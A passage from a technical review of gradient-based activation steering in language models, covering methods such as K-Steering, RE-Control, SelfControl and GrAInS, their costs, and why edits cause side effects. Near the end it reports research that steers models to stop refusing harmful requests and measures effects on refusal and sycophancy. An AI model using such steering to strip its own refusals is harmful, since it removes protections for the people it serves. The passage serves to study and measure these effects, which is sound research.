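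RE-Control takes far more steps, between 30 and 200 per token depending on the model and dataset, again without normalising. It has no explicit penalty on the size of the edit, so it limits the edit by keeping α and the number of steps small. When Kong and colleagues raised these settings too far, measures of coherence and variety fell almost to zero. Ashrafi and colleagues took 100 steps and found that rewards declined with more steps.

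SelfControl normalises its gradient, then searches for a step length that raises the score. The search guards against steps too long for the linear approximation to hold, but each length it tries requires more computation.

All of these methods push a score as high as the settings allow. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a value function and steers toward an intensity that the user chooses. If the objective is the squared distance from that target, its gradient shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the target. Normalising the gradient would keep the step length constant, so the prediction would jump back and forth across the target.

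K-Steering also has a way to remove an attribute in one step with no strength to tune. With v as the gradient of the unwanted attribute's logit, it replaces h with

h′ = h − 2 (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

This is a reflection, which reverses the part of h along v without changing the length of h. If v points along the first entry, (2, 1) becomes (−2, 1). Directional ablation, a common method for fixed vectors, would delete that part and give (0, 1).

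When h already points away from the attribute, the formula raises the logit it should lower. For example, it turns (−2, 1) into (2, 1). In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, reflection had a higher steering score than ablation for six of ten debate styles. Of the six tones tested, ablation scored higher on five and tied on the other. The largest gap was for the "expert" tone, where ablation scored 0.70 and reflection 0.43.

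### How well K-Steering controls several attributes

The main K-Steering experiments used one gradient step at one layer, on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The baselines were CAA and deep causal transcoding, which finds candidate vectors without labelled examples. Because strengths are not comparable between methods, Oozeer and colleagues ran a binary search over strengths for each combination of attributes, typically starting with a range of 0.1 to 1,024. At each of 12 strengths, GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of 20 texts from 0 to 100. If more than one text scored below a threshold, the search moved to lower strengths; otherwise, it moved to higher ones.

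Each method thus ran at about the greatest strength that left its text coherent. The coherence thresholds were lenient, between 30 and 60 on a scale where 50 means the model is rambling. The judge's instructions also excluded factual accuracy, so the search could have settled on strengths that made the text less accurate.

A second classifier, trained on the model's final layer, measured how much the steering raised the probability of the chosen attributes. For a single tone on OLMo, K-Steering raised it by 0.37 and CAA by 0.11. For three tones at once, the increases fell to 0.09 and 0.04. K-Steering beat CAA in 14 of 15 such comparisons, all except the one for pairs of tones on Mistral.

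The second classifier has the same design as the one that supplies the gradient and learned the same labels, so it may respond to changes that a reader would not notice. To check, Oozeer and colleagues took the attribute combination with the largest gap between K-Steering and CAA in each of the 15 settings and asked GPT-4o mini which texts showed the attributes more strongly. It agreed with the classifier in 10 of the 15 cases, but in only two of the five that involved three attributes. Random guessing would agree at least 10 times about 15% of the time, and these cases should have been the easiest to tell apart. K-Steering's advantage in the text itself is plausible for one or two attributes but unproven for three.

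Oozeer and colleagues also checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using three questions from each. Llama scored 57.3% both unsteered and with K-Steering, but between 52.8% and 55.5% with CAA. On OLMo, K-Steering matched the unsteered score to three decimal places, whether it steered toward one, two or three tones.

With 171 questions, this test could miss a modest loss of knowledge. The match is also so exact that the steering may hardly have acted on these prompts. Each prompt contained three worked examples, which made it long, and averaging over positions shortens the steps on long text.

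### Is the gradient better than a fixed vector or a random search?

RE-Control offers a fairly direct comparison between gradients and fixed vectors. Kong and colleagues also steered the same layer with the weights of a linear regression that predicts the reward. They tested both on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations focused on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on SHP, a set of questions from Reddit. GPT-4 judged how often each response was better than the one that people had preferred in the dataset:

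| Model and dataset | Unsteered | Fixed vector | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 57.6% | 64.3% | 75.6% |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 42.3% | 52.6% | 58.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 40.3% | 49.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 56.3% | 57.0% | 71.0% |

RE-Control did better in every row. The HH-RLHF figures come from 300 prompts, so the 5.4-point gap for Falcon could be due to chance, but the consistent direction is good evidence that the gradients helped. Part of the advantage may come from better training data. The regression used hidden states from the end of the prompt, while the value function also learned from states throughout the response.

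Pref-CTRL's gains over RE-Control are smaller. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, its win rate was 0.2 to 1.3 points higher across two models and both datasets. Ashrafi and colleagues mark all four differences as statistically significant, but 0.2 points is two responses in a thousand, too few to rule out chance. With a Llama model as the judge, the gain was 6.7 points in one of the four settings and at most 1 point in the others.

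The two studies also differ on how this kind of steering compares with fine-tuning. Kong and colleagues reported a higher average reward for RE-Control than for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected responses. In the tests by Ashrafi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 preferred the fine-tuned model to both steering methods in all four settings.

SelfControl performs well on some tasks. It reduced Llama-2-7B's average toxicity score, as measured by Perspective API, from 0.440 to 0.285. In a privacy test, the number of answers that revealed a person's correct email address fell from 58 to 0, although a nonsensical answer would also count as a success. On grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 37.3%, slightly above the 35.0% it reached when prompted to reason step by step.

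Cai and colleagues ran SelfControl with a random vector in place of the gradient, while still searching for the step length that gave the best score. Llama-2's toxicity fell to 0.264, lower than with the gradient. Mistral's fell from 0.427 to 0.296, compared with 0.282 with the gradient. In these toxicity tests, most of the benefit seems to have come from trying several edits and keeping the ones the model rated well. Choosing among samples also accounted for much of PPLM's success on sentiment.

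Kanai and colleagues replace the gradient with random noise. Their method adds the noise to the final hidden states, generates a batch of complete responses, and shifts the average of the noise toward the edits that earned high rewards. It needs no value function, and they report higher rewards than RE-Control achieves. Random steps raise a score less efficiently than gradient steps, but the method can test them on the finished text, while a gradient step relies on a prediction of how that text will score.

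### Computing the gradients in advance

SelfControl is slow because it backpropagates repeatedly, so Cai and colleagues trained a reusable module to imitate it. They ran the full method on 100 starting prompts, collected up to 800 examples of edited hidden states, and trained a short prefix of artificial tokens at each layer to reproduce them. The prefix reduced toxicity about as well as the full method did, but it raised accuracy on the mathematics problems only from 26.6% to 27.1%. Cai and colleagues suspect that the prefix had too few training examples. Another possibility is that much the same edits reduce toxicity for every prompt, while the edits that help with a mathematics problem probably depend on the problem.

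GrAInS, from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), uses gradients to decide which input tokens a steering vector should come from. For each of 50 examples with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, it differentiates

log P(preferred answer) − log P(dispreferred answer)

with respect to the input tokens. To avoid relying on the gradient at a single point, it averages the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, a technique called integrated gradients. It then picks the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and the three that most favour the other.

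The software masks each group of tokens in turn and records how the hidden state at the last position changes. Principal component analysis finds the main direction of these changes across the 50 examples, separately for each group and layer. The difference between the two directions is the steering vector v. During generation, GrAInS adds v at every layer and position and restores the original length of the hidden state:

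h′ = (h + λv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖

Here λ sets the strength. GrAInS is a hybrid method: it uses gradients to help choose the vector v, but it never moves the hidden state along a gradient, and v is the same for every input. The measured side effects of GrAInS are therefore evidence about steering with fixed vectors.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GrAInS raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.2% to 47.4%, compared with 44.6% for CAA. On MMLU, GrAInS left accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.2% compared with 69.3% without steering, while CAA lowered it to 51.5%.

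Nguyen and colleagues attribute the small loss to their choice of tokens. But in-context vectors, an older method, also kept MMLU accuracy at 69.2% without selecting tokens by gradient. Both methods restore the length of the hidden state, which may explain more of the result than the gradients do.

### Running costs

The timings below come from different machines and tasks, so each can be compared only with the unsteered figure beside it. The estimates for K-Steering and Pref-CTRL assume a model of dimension 4,096.

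| Method | Gradient | What moves | Steps | Cost when generating text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Carried back | Key-value cache | 3 or 10 per token, normalised | 14 s per text, against 0.2 s |
| K-Steering | Same layer | Residual stream | Usually 1, not normalised | About 2.2 million multiplications per position and step |
| RE-Control | Same layer | Final hidden state | 30 to 200 per token, not normalised | 0.85 hours, against 0.60 (Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF) |
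| Pref-CTRL | Same layer | Final hidden state | 100 per token, not normalised | About 6.7 billion multiplications per token, similar to a forward pass of a 7B model |
| SelfControl | Carried back | Prompt's keys and values | Several, normalised, with a length search | 54.6 s, against 5.8 s |
| SelfControl prefix | In advance only | Prefix at each layer | None | 5.82 s, against 5.79 s |
| GrAInS | In advance only | Residual stream, all layers | Fixed vector, length restored | About 3.6% fewer tokens per second |

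## Why does the step change more than the intended attribute?

A normalised gradient step moves the hidden state by εu, where u is the unit vector along the gradient. Suppose the model represents some other feature along a different unit vector f. The reading of that feature, f · h, then changes by

f · εu = ε cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and u. In the worked example with u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and ε = 0.1, a feature with direction f = (0, 1, 0) moves by 0.08. Its reading would stay the same only if the two directions were at right angles, and a model with more features than dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles.

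Overlap explains only part of the side effects. The attribute model may also have learned to score something other than the intended attribute, later layers transform the step, and repeated steps can carry the hidden state far from any the language model normally produces.

### Small overlaps with many features

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the step and an unrelated feature's direction is typically about 1/64, so a step of length ε changes that feature's reading by only about 0.016ε. But if the model represents 100,000 such features, the squared changes add up to 100,000 × ε²/4,096, or about 24ε², which makes the combined change about 5ε. The combined change can exceed the length of the step because the features overlap, so one step changes many readings.

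Rearranging the features would not remove the problem. For any 100,000 unit vectors in this 4,096-dimensional space, the sum of their squared cosines with the step averages 100,000/4,096 over all possible step directions. An arrangement that lowers this sum for some directions therefore raises it for others.

Whether the change matters depends on the later layers. Shi and colleagues describe how a nonlinear decoder can suppress small interference between features but also shrinks the values it is meant to recover. The simplest such decoder is a threshold. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 features are present in the current text, each with a strength of 1, and later layers act on a feature only if its reading exceeds 0.5. The 50 present features already disturb the other readings, typically by √50/64 ≈ 0.11, which pushes only 0.3 absent features over the threshold on average. A step with ε = 1 acts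 like one more present feature and raises that number to about 0.4. A step with ε = 10 raises the typical disturbance to 0.19, and about 450 absent features cross the threshold.

The strengths and the threshold are invented, but they show how lengthening a harmless step can make it harmful. As ε increases, the disturbance to each reading grows in proportion, but the number of features that cross the threshold stays near zero at first and then rises steeply.

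A step changes related features more than unrelated ones. If the directions for formality and politeness have a cosine of 0.5, a step toward politeness changes formality by 0.5ε, which is 32 times the typical change for an unrelated feature. A threshold also blocks less of this change, because polite texts are often formal. Formality is therefore likely to be above the threshold already, and the later layers then receive the whole change. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, overlap caused little error because the features seldom occurred together, but related features often do.

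### An attribute model that has learned the wrong thing

Even if all feature directions were orthogonal, the gradient could still point partly along several of them, because the attribute model learns from examples, and in most datasets the attribute is correlated with other properties.

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for positive tone, but 80% of the positive training texts and only 20% of the negative ones are about films. Suppose also that tone and film each have a strength of 1 when present. The difference between the two average hidden states is then the tone direction plus 0.6 times the film direction. A step of length ε along this difference raises tone by 0.86ε and film by 0.51ε. Collecting more texts from the same source would not help, because the 0.6 comes from a real difference in how often the two groups discuss films.

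That calculation is for a fixed steering vector. A classifier may do better, since film adds nothing to its predictions if it can detect tone perfectly. When its detection of tone is noisy, however, film improves its predictions, so training gives film some weight and the gradient includes film too. This seems to be why steering away from toxicity with PPLM also steered away from minority groups.

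Small samples add a different kind of error. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built artificial hidden states in which they knew the true direction of the attribute. Each state was a sum of that direction and a random handful of other features. They subtracted averages to get a fixed vector μ and measured its cosine with the true direction. The best predictor of that cosine was a signal-to-noise ratio:

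SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance with the attribute + total variance without it)

The rank correlation was 0.91, and a short derivation suggests why. With n examples in each group, chance differences in the other features add roughly the total variance divided by n to the squared length of μ. The squared cosine is therefore about 1 − 1/(n × SNR). At an SNR of 0.1, about 20% of the vector's squared length comes from unrelated features with 50 examples in each group, and about 2% with 500.

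The largest overlap between any two features had almost no correlation with the ratio (−0.01). In this artificial setting, then, the ratio mostly reflects how well the averages recover the true direction, and is a poor measure of how tightly the model packs its features. The experiment did not measure what happens to the other features when someone adds μ. In real models, across 38 multiple-choice datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the answers. A researcher could use the ratio to spot a poorly estimated direction, but a direction contaminated by film would easily get a high ratio, because the two groups of texts differ in how often they mention films.

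### What later layers do with the step

So far, the changes have all occurred at the edited layer. With F again standing for the later layers and J for the matrix of its derivatives,

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

A later feature with direction g changes by g · Jδ, which can be large even when g · δ is zero. In the worked example, the step (0.06, 0.08, 0) does not change the third entry of h = (0, 0, 1). But suppose a neuron in the next layer adds max(0, 5h₁ + h₃ − 1) to that entry. The neuron adds 0 without the step and 0.3 with it, so the step raises the third entry by 30% one layer later.

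In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) traced the consequences of an edit in a task where they knew what those consequences should be. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped that bit in the hidden state at layer 12 and left the written text unchanged. The edit used differences between average hidden states, restricted to 16 dimensions, so it was closer to a fixed vector than to a gradient step.

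The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When it wrote its own sequence of states under the second set, about 86% of the sequences followed the altered state at each of the next three moves.

A correct edit should produce these later changes. For example, if a subject becomes plural, its verb should change too. Counting every downstream difference as an off-target change would overstate the side effects, so a fair count requires deciding which changes should follow from the intended one.

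The path from the edit to its effects also differed between the two sets of rules. Under the first, disabling one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, while under the second, no single component accounted for more than 24%. An unwanted effect could therefore be simple to block in one version of a task and impractical to block in a very similar version.

Shih and colleagues then tried to get the same result with a function vector, a fixed steering vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. Under the first set of rules, it produced the target state in 64% of new examples, but the change was 2.19 times as long as the direct edit. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the change's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions used for the direct edit. Later layers may have used some of the rest, but the direct edit succeeded more often without it, which suggests that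 much of the change was unnecessary.

Longer steps can also badly violate the approximation with J, which implies that doubling a step doubles all of its effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single fixed vector to steer toward four different tasks, including negative sentiment, when added at four different lengths. Each length produced its own task and not the other three. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward one task and whose sum steered toward an unrelated third.

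Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, which shows that the behavior is possible but not how common it is. A vector computed from averages or taken from a probe might behave more regularly, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But nobody has a definition of a "natural" direction that would rule out the odd cases in advance. So someone who measures the side effects of a short step cannot simply scale them up to predict those of a long one.

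### Steps that leave the ordinary range

Hidden states from real text occupy only part of the space. They vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a gradient step is not adjusted for this.

A simple example is a hidden state with two entries, whose standard deviations across ordinary texts are 1 and 0.01, and a probe that gives them weights of 1 and 10. The second entry accounts for only 1% of the variation in the probe's logit, but the gradient points almost entirely along it because its weight is ten times as large. A step of length 0.1 along the gradient therefore moves the first entry by 0.01 standard deviations and the second by 10. If the probe's output probability was 0.5 before the step, it is 0.73 afterward.

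The training data do little to prevent this, because changing the second weight from 10 to 0 would barely alter the probe's predictions on ordinary texts. A penalty on large weights would help, but the same problem can still occur in any direction where the data vary little. After the step, the later layers receive a hidden state unlike those they were trained on, and their response is hard to predict.

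Adversarial examples in image recognition arise in a similar way. An attacker follows a classifier's gradient to make tiny changes to many pixels, and the classifier mislabels the object even though a person sees no difference. Shi and colleagues list this vulnerability among the phenomena that superposition may explain. If features overlap, an attacker can make small changes along many directions, and their effects on one reading add up. In gradient steering, the attribute model takes the classifier's place, and its score can rise without the attribute appearing in the text.

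Repeated steps increase the risk because each gradient is computed at a hidden state further from the attribute model's training data. The incoherent text that RE-Control produced at high settings fits this explanation, but it could also come from overlap or later layers.

A fixed vector can also push the hidden state out of its ordinary range if the coefficient is large. Shih and colleagues compared function vectors with the natural change in the hidden state when a model performs a task. To measure that change, they gave the model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, then the same examples with correct answers, and recorded how far the hidden state at the last token moved. The task was changing verbs to the past tense for Qwen and translating English to Spanish for Llama. The function vectors that worked best were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times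 as long in Llama.

At those lengths, the vectors had 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the natural hidden states at the chosen layer and every later one. When shortened to the natural length, they had almost no effect. Copying in the natural hidden state at the chosen layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying at all those layers. Evidently the hidden state at one layer isn't enough to set the task, so a vector used only at that layer has to be unnaturally long to make up for it.

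Direction also mattered more for Llama, which responded mainly to the vector for the right task, than for Qwen, which responded to several structured vectors of the same length. Shih and colleagues chose settings with strong effects, and both experiments edited one token at one layer, so ratios such as 77 are not typical of all steering. A gradient step with a small ε may stay much closer to the natural size. Still, the experiments show that steering can succeed at the intended task even when the hidden state looks abnormal.

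### Directions that predict but do not control

If a direction controls behaviour only weakly, the user has to take a longer step to get a given effect, and the longer step also changes overlapping features more. Several studies have tested how well a probe's direction controls the attribute the probe predicts.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found no consistent gain from steering, even though its probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 76% of the time, using the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles. But on a second set of puzzles, the model's confidence in its tokens and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. The probe may partly have been detecting how hard the question was, and editing the hidden state to resemble that of an easy question doesn't make the question easier.

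Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe favoured the correct one in 74% of 73 pairs, so its signal did not reflect difficulty alone. The steering test is weaker than it first appears because it was small and used directions from probes in earlier work on the same model.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on models that act step by step. One task was to move through a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles, and the other was to shop on a simulated website. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which available action would lead to the best outcome. In the grid, the probe picked the best action while the model picked a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in under 2%.

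They then tried to bring the model's choices into line with the probe's. One method moved the hidden state along the probe's direction. The other, Natural Value Transport, used the changes that occur in hidden states when the value of an action really changes. In the grid, for example, they took two otherwise matching observations, one with a cell blocked and one with it free, and recorded the difference in hidden states, Δh, and in the values of the four moves, Δv. From many such pairs they fitted a matrix B so that

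Δh ≈ B Δv

and then used B to turn a desired change in value into an edit.

A probe finds the combination of entries that best predicts the attribute's value, while B describes how the entries change when the value changes. In the two-entry example above, if the attribute normally changes only the first entry, B would point along that entry and the probe's gradient would point along the second. A separate mathematical objection to adding a probe's weights to a hidden state concerns how to measure distance.

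Steps along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' preferences. Luo and colleagues found more consistent effects with B, especially at later layers. They also tested probe steps of the same length as the steps from B, so length alone does not explain the difference. Using the probe to decide when to intervene and B to make the edit raised the larger Qwen model's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

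This is good evidence against using a probe's gradient just because the probe is accurate. It is less clear that natural changes have fewer side effects, because B will also include anything that regularly changes along with the value. The matched grid observations limit this problem, but in the shopping task the researchers compared different products, which may differ in many ways besides their value.

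Linear methods can sometimes both predict and control an outcome. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treated prediction and control as separate problems in a model that controls a robot, and found linear methods competitive with much more flexible nonlinear ones at both. Its definition of control requires only that the physical outcome moves in the intended direction as the step grows, so the result does not show that other outcomes stay unchanged.

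### Would single-purpose neurons make steering cleaner?

The overlap calculation assumed that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions. Researchers have often cited neurons that respond to unrelated things as evidence of this. Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they misread that evidence.

In a famous case from an image model, a car feature appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover it, now thinks nothing later in the network recovers the car from that combination. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata notes that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

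The next month, Anthropic published related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

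This is not settled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. But when they switched off the weakest 92.2% of a Qwen model's neuron activations, its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

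A gradient step can change several features even if every neuron has a single purpose. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that whether a neuron has a single purpose is separate from whether feature directions overlap. For example, two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) both affect each of two neurons, but the directions are at right angles, so a step along one does not change the other. The reverse can happen in the residual stream, where single-purpose neurons can add overlapping vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and each adds its own vector to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. However training arranges those vectors, the root-mean-square cosine between them is at least 1/65, and this minimum is almost the same as the value for random directions.

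Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects models to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where the resulting noise would disrupt computation. If that is right, the findings about neurons and the overlap calculation are both correct, and most steering changes the residual stream, where the features overlap.

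Single-purpose neurons would still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the vectors that neurons add as fixed steering vectors and found that they steered about as well as trained methods. Researchers know what such a vector means before they add it, so it is less likely to include an unnoticed correlate such as film. They could also compare the neurons' activations before and after a gradient step to see which other concepts had changed. There might be many, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

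## How large are the side effects, and can they be predicted?

Most measurements of side effects come from fixed steering vectors, but some findings should also hold for gradient steps. The later layers receive only the edited hidden state, so they respond to a given edit the same way whether it came from a fixed vector or a fresh gradient. Findings about this response should therefore also apply, as should findings about what a given test can detect.

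The size of the side effects needs its own test, because a gradient step can point in a different direction for each token. Any method of predicting them also needs its own test, because the step can't be computed until there is a text.

### How 67 behaviours affect one another

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour changes dozens of others. Their 67 behaviours include empathy, refusal and adding security checks to code. For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, using the models Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

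They first found the range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent. They then steered at five strengths within that range and generated four texts at each strength for each of 96 prompts, or about 128,000 texts per model. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every text on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores. Its slope shows how quickly behaviour j changes as the steering toward behaviour i gets stronger. The average slope over all prompts, M_ij, is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix. Multiplying it by the width w_i of the range of strengths gives the total change:

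Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

If the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the slope is 5 points per unit, the total change from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points. Steering from zero to either end would produce about half of that.

The vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted in 47 to 52 of the 67 cases, depending on the model. In those cases, 33% to 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering toward clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. The experiment could rarely detect changes below about 0.1 points, so the median over all possible side effects would be lower.

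Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The measured side effects were roughly thirty times larger. Although the control was small, this gap suggests that chance overlaps with thousands of unrelated features have little effect on these behaviours at moderate strengths, and that most of the measured side effects come from systematic relations between behaviours.

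A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from terse answers to elaborate ones with more initiative, examples and background. Someone who counts thirty side effects may therefore be seeing largely one change, fuller replies. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for the judge's response to length. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern in the same scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance.

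About half of the individual side effects were mostly something other than this pattern. On the two Gemma models, this was also true of the effects on core safety behaviours such as refusal. A user who corrected only for changes in answer length would miss these effects.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Steering toward one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering toward the second affects the first. A common check before steering is to compute the cosine between the two steering vectors, on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects, but the cosine can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty,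 while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

This can happen because the direction that steers a behaviour may differ from the direction along which later layers read it. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and disclosure are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. Suppose later layers read thoroughness along (1, −2) and disclosure along (1, 0). Then:

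effect of thoroughness steering on disclosure = (1, 0) · (1, 0) = 1

effect of disclosure steering on thoroughness = (0.8, 0.6) · (1, −2) = −0.4

Each vector still raises its own behaviour, one by 1 and the other by 0.8. The cosine compares only the two steering vectors, so it cannot show the conflict.

Asymmetry explains only part of the cosine's failure to predict side effects. A symmetric measure must get the sign of one effect wrong in each pair with opposite signs, but it could still get the sign right for 87% to 91% of the effects in mutually significant pairs. The cosine explained only 1% to 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several variants explained 19% to 23%, but Ong and colleagues needed the measured matrix to identify the best variant for each model.

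The cosine also does not measure how easily a behaviour changes. The identity of the affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the effects, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour.

A low cosine with the refusal direction is little assurance that a steering vector will leave a model's safety refusals intact. A vector's cosine with that direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

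### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method uses separate directions for steering a behaviour and for reading it. They generated 1,288 to 2,039 texts per model without steering, had the judge score them, and recorded the hidden states at two layers: the one where the vector would be added, and another four or five layers later. For each behaviour j, they fitted a linear probe r_j that predicts the judge's score from the later hidden state. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one:

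h_later ≈ W h_earlier

Adding the steering vector v_i at the earlier layer should then move the later hidden state by about W v_i, and the probe gives the forecast:

forecast_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

A positive number means behaviour j should increase. The user can sort the forecasts by size to see which behaviours to check first. The method does not use any steered text.

The matrix W stands in for J, the matrix of derivatives of the later layers, but W is an average over many texts. For a gradient step, the software could substitute the step for v_i. It could also backpropagate from each probe to the edited layer, which would give an estimate for the current text without W. Ong and colleagues tested only fixed vectors, so the accuracy of either version is unknown.

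The test of the forecasts left out each steered behaviour in turn and compared the predicted order of its side effects with the measured order. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical.

| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probes without W | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
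| Probes with W | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar steered behaviour | Measured side effects of other vectors | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The method predicts side effects better than the cosine does, but it falls far short of the limit. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the method's correlations drop to between 0.22 and 0.30.

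For the 10% of effects with the largest forecasts, the method predicted the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time, and the difference between it and the method was too small to distinguish from chance. The method's clearer advantages are that it ranks the effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

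When these flagged effects were among the largest tenth measured, the predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time. But these flagged effects included only 18% to 23% of that largest tenth. Flagging half of all effects raised this share to 62% to 69%, with the predicted sign right in 85% to 88% of cases. The predictions are useful for deciding which effects to test, but they can't replace testing.

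A simpler rule, which ranks behaviours by how much they changed under other vectors, was better than the forecasts at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours this rule ranked highest, 42% to 54% were among the most affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecasts. The rule requires many steering experiments, which the forecasts are meant to avoid, but someone who steers the same model repeatedly would collect the data anyway.

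Most of the error seems to come from the probes, because when Ong and colleagues replaced W v_i with the actual change in the later hidden state, the correlation improved clearly only on Gemma-3-12B, to 0.45. The scores are also open to doubt. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but a human rater, who was one of the researchers, reached the agreement target on only four of 15 behaviours.

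### Side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that they first released as SteeringControl, compared five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. All five use fixed directions. Three add the direction to the hidden state, and two remove the hidden state's component along it. The researchers steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less bias, then looked for other changes across 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

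entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average covers the datasets outside the steered category. Squaring counts improvements as well as losses, since both are unintended. It also gives more weight to large changes, but the total can still hide them. If one of 16 datasets falls by 40 percentage points and the others stay the same, entanglement is only 10%.

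Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, changed much more, as did moral and political judgements. In both groups, entanglement was above 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. The largest single deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%.

The size and direction of a side effect sometimes depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left on Gemma and to the right on Llama, with shifts of up to 28%. Removing refusal made Llama much worse on tests of explicit bias and morality but had little effect on Qwen. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same method and goal.

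The test format could partly explain why reasoning held up while social behaviour changed. Siu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for most of the reasoning tests and a judge model for social behaviour. But format cannot be the whole explanation, because results also changed on the moral and political questions, which have a fixed set of answers too.

### Steering compared with prompting

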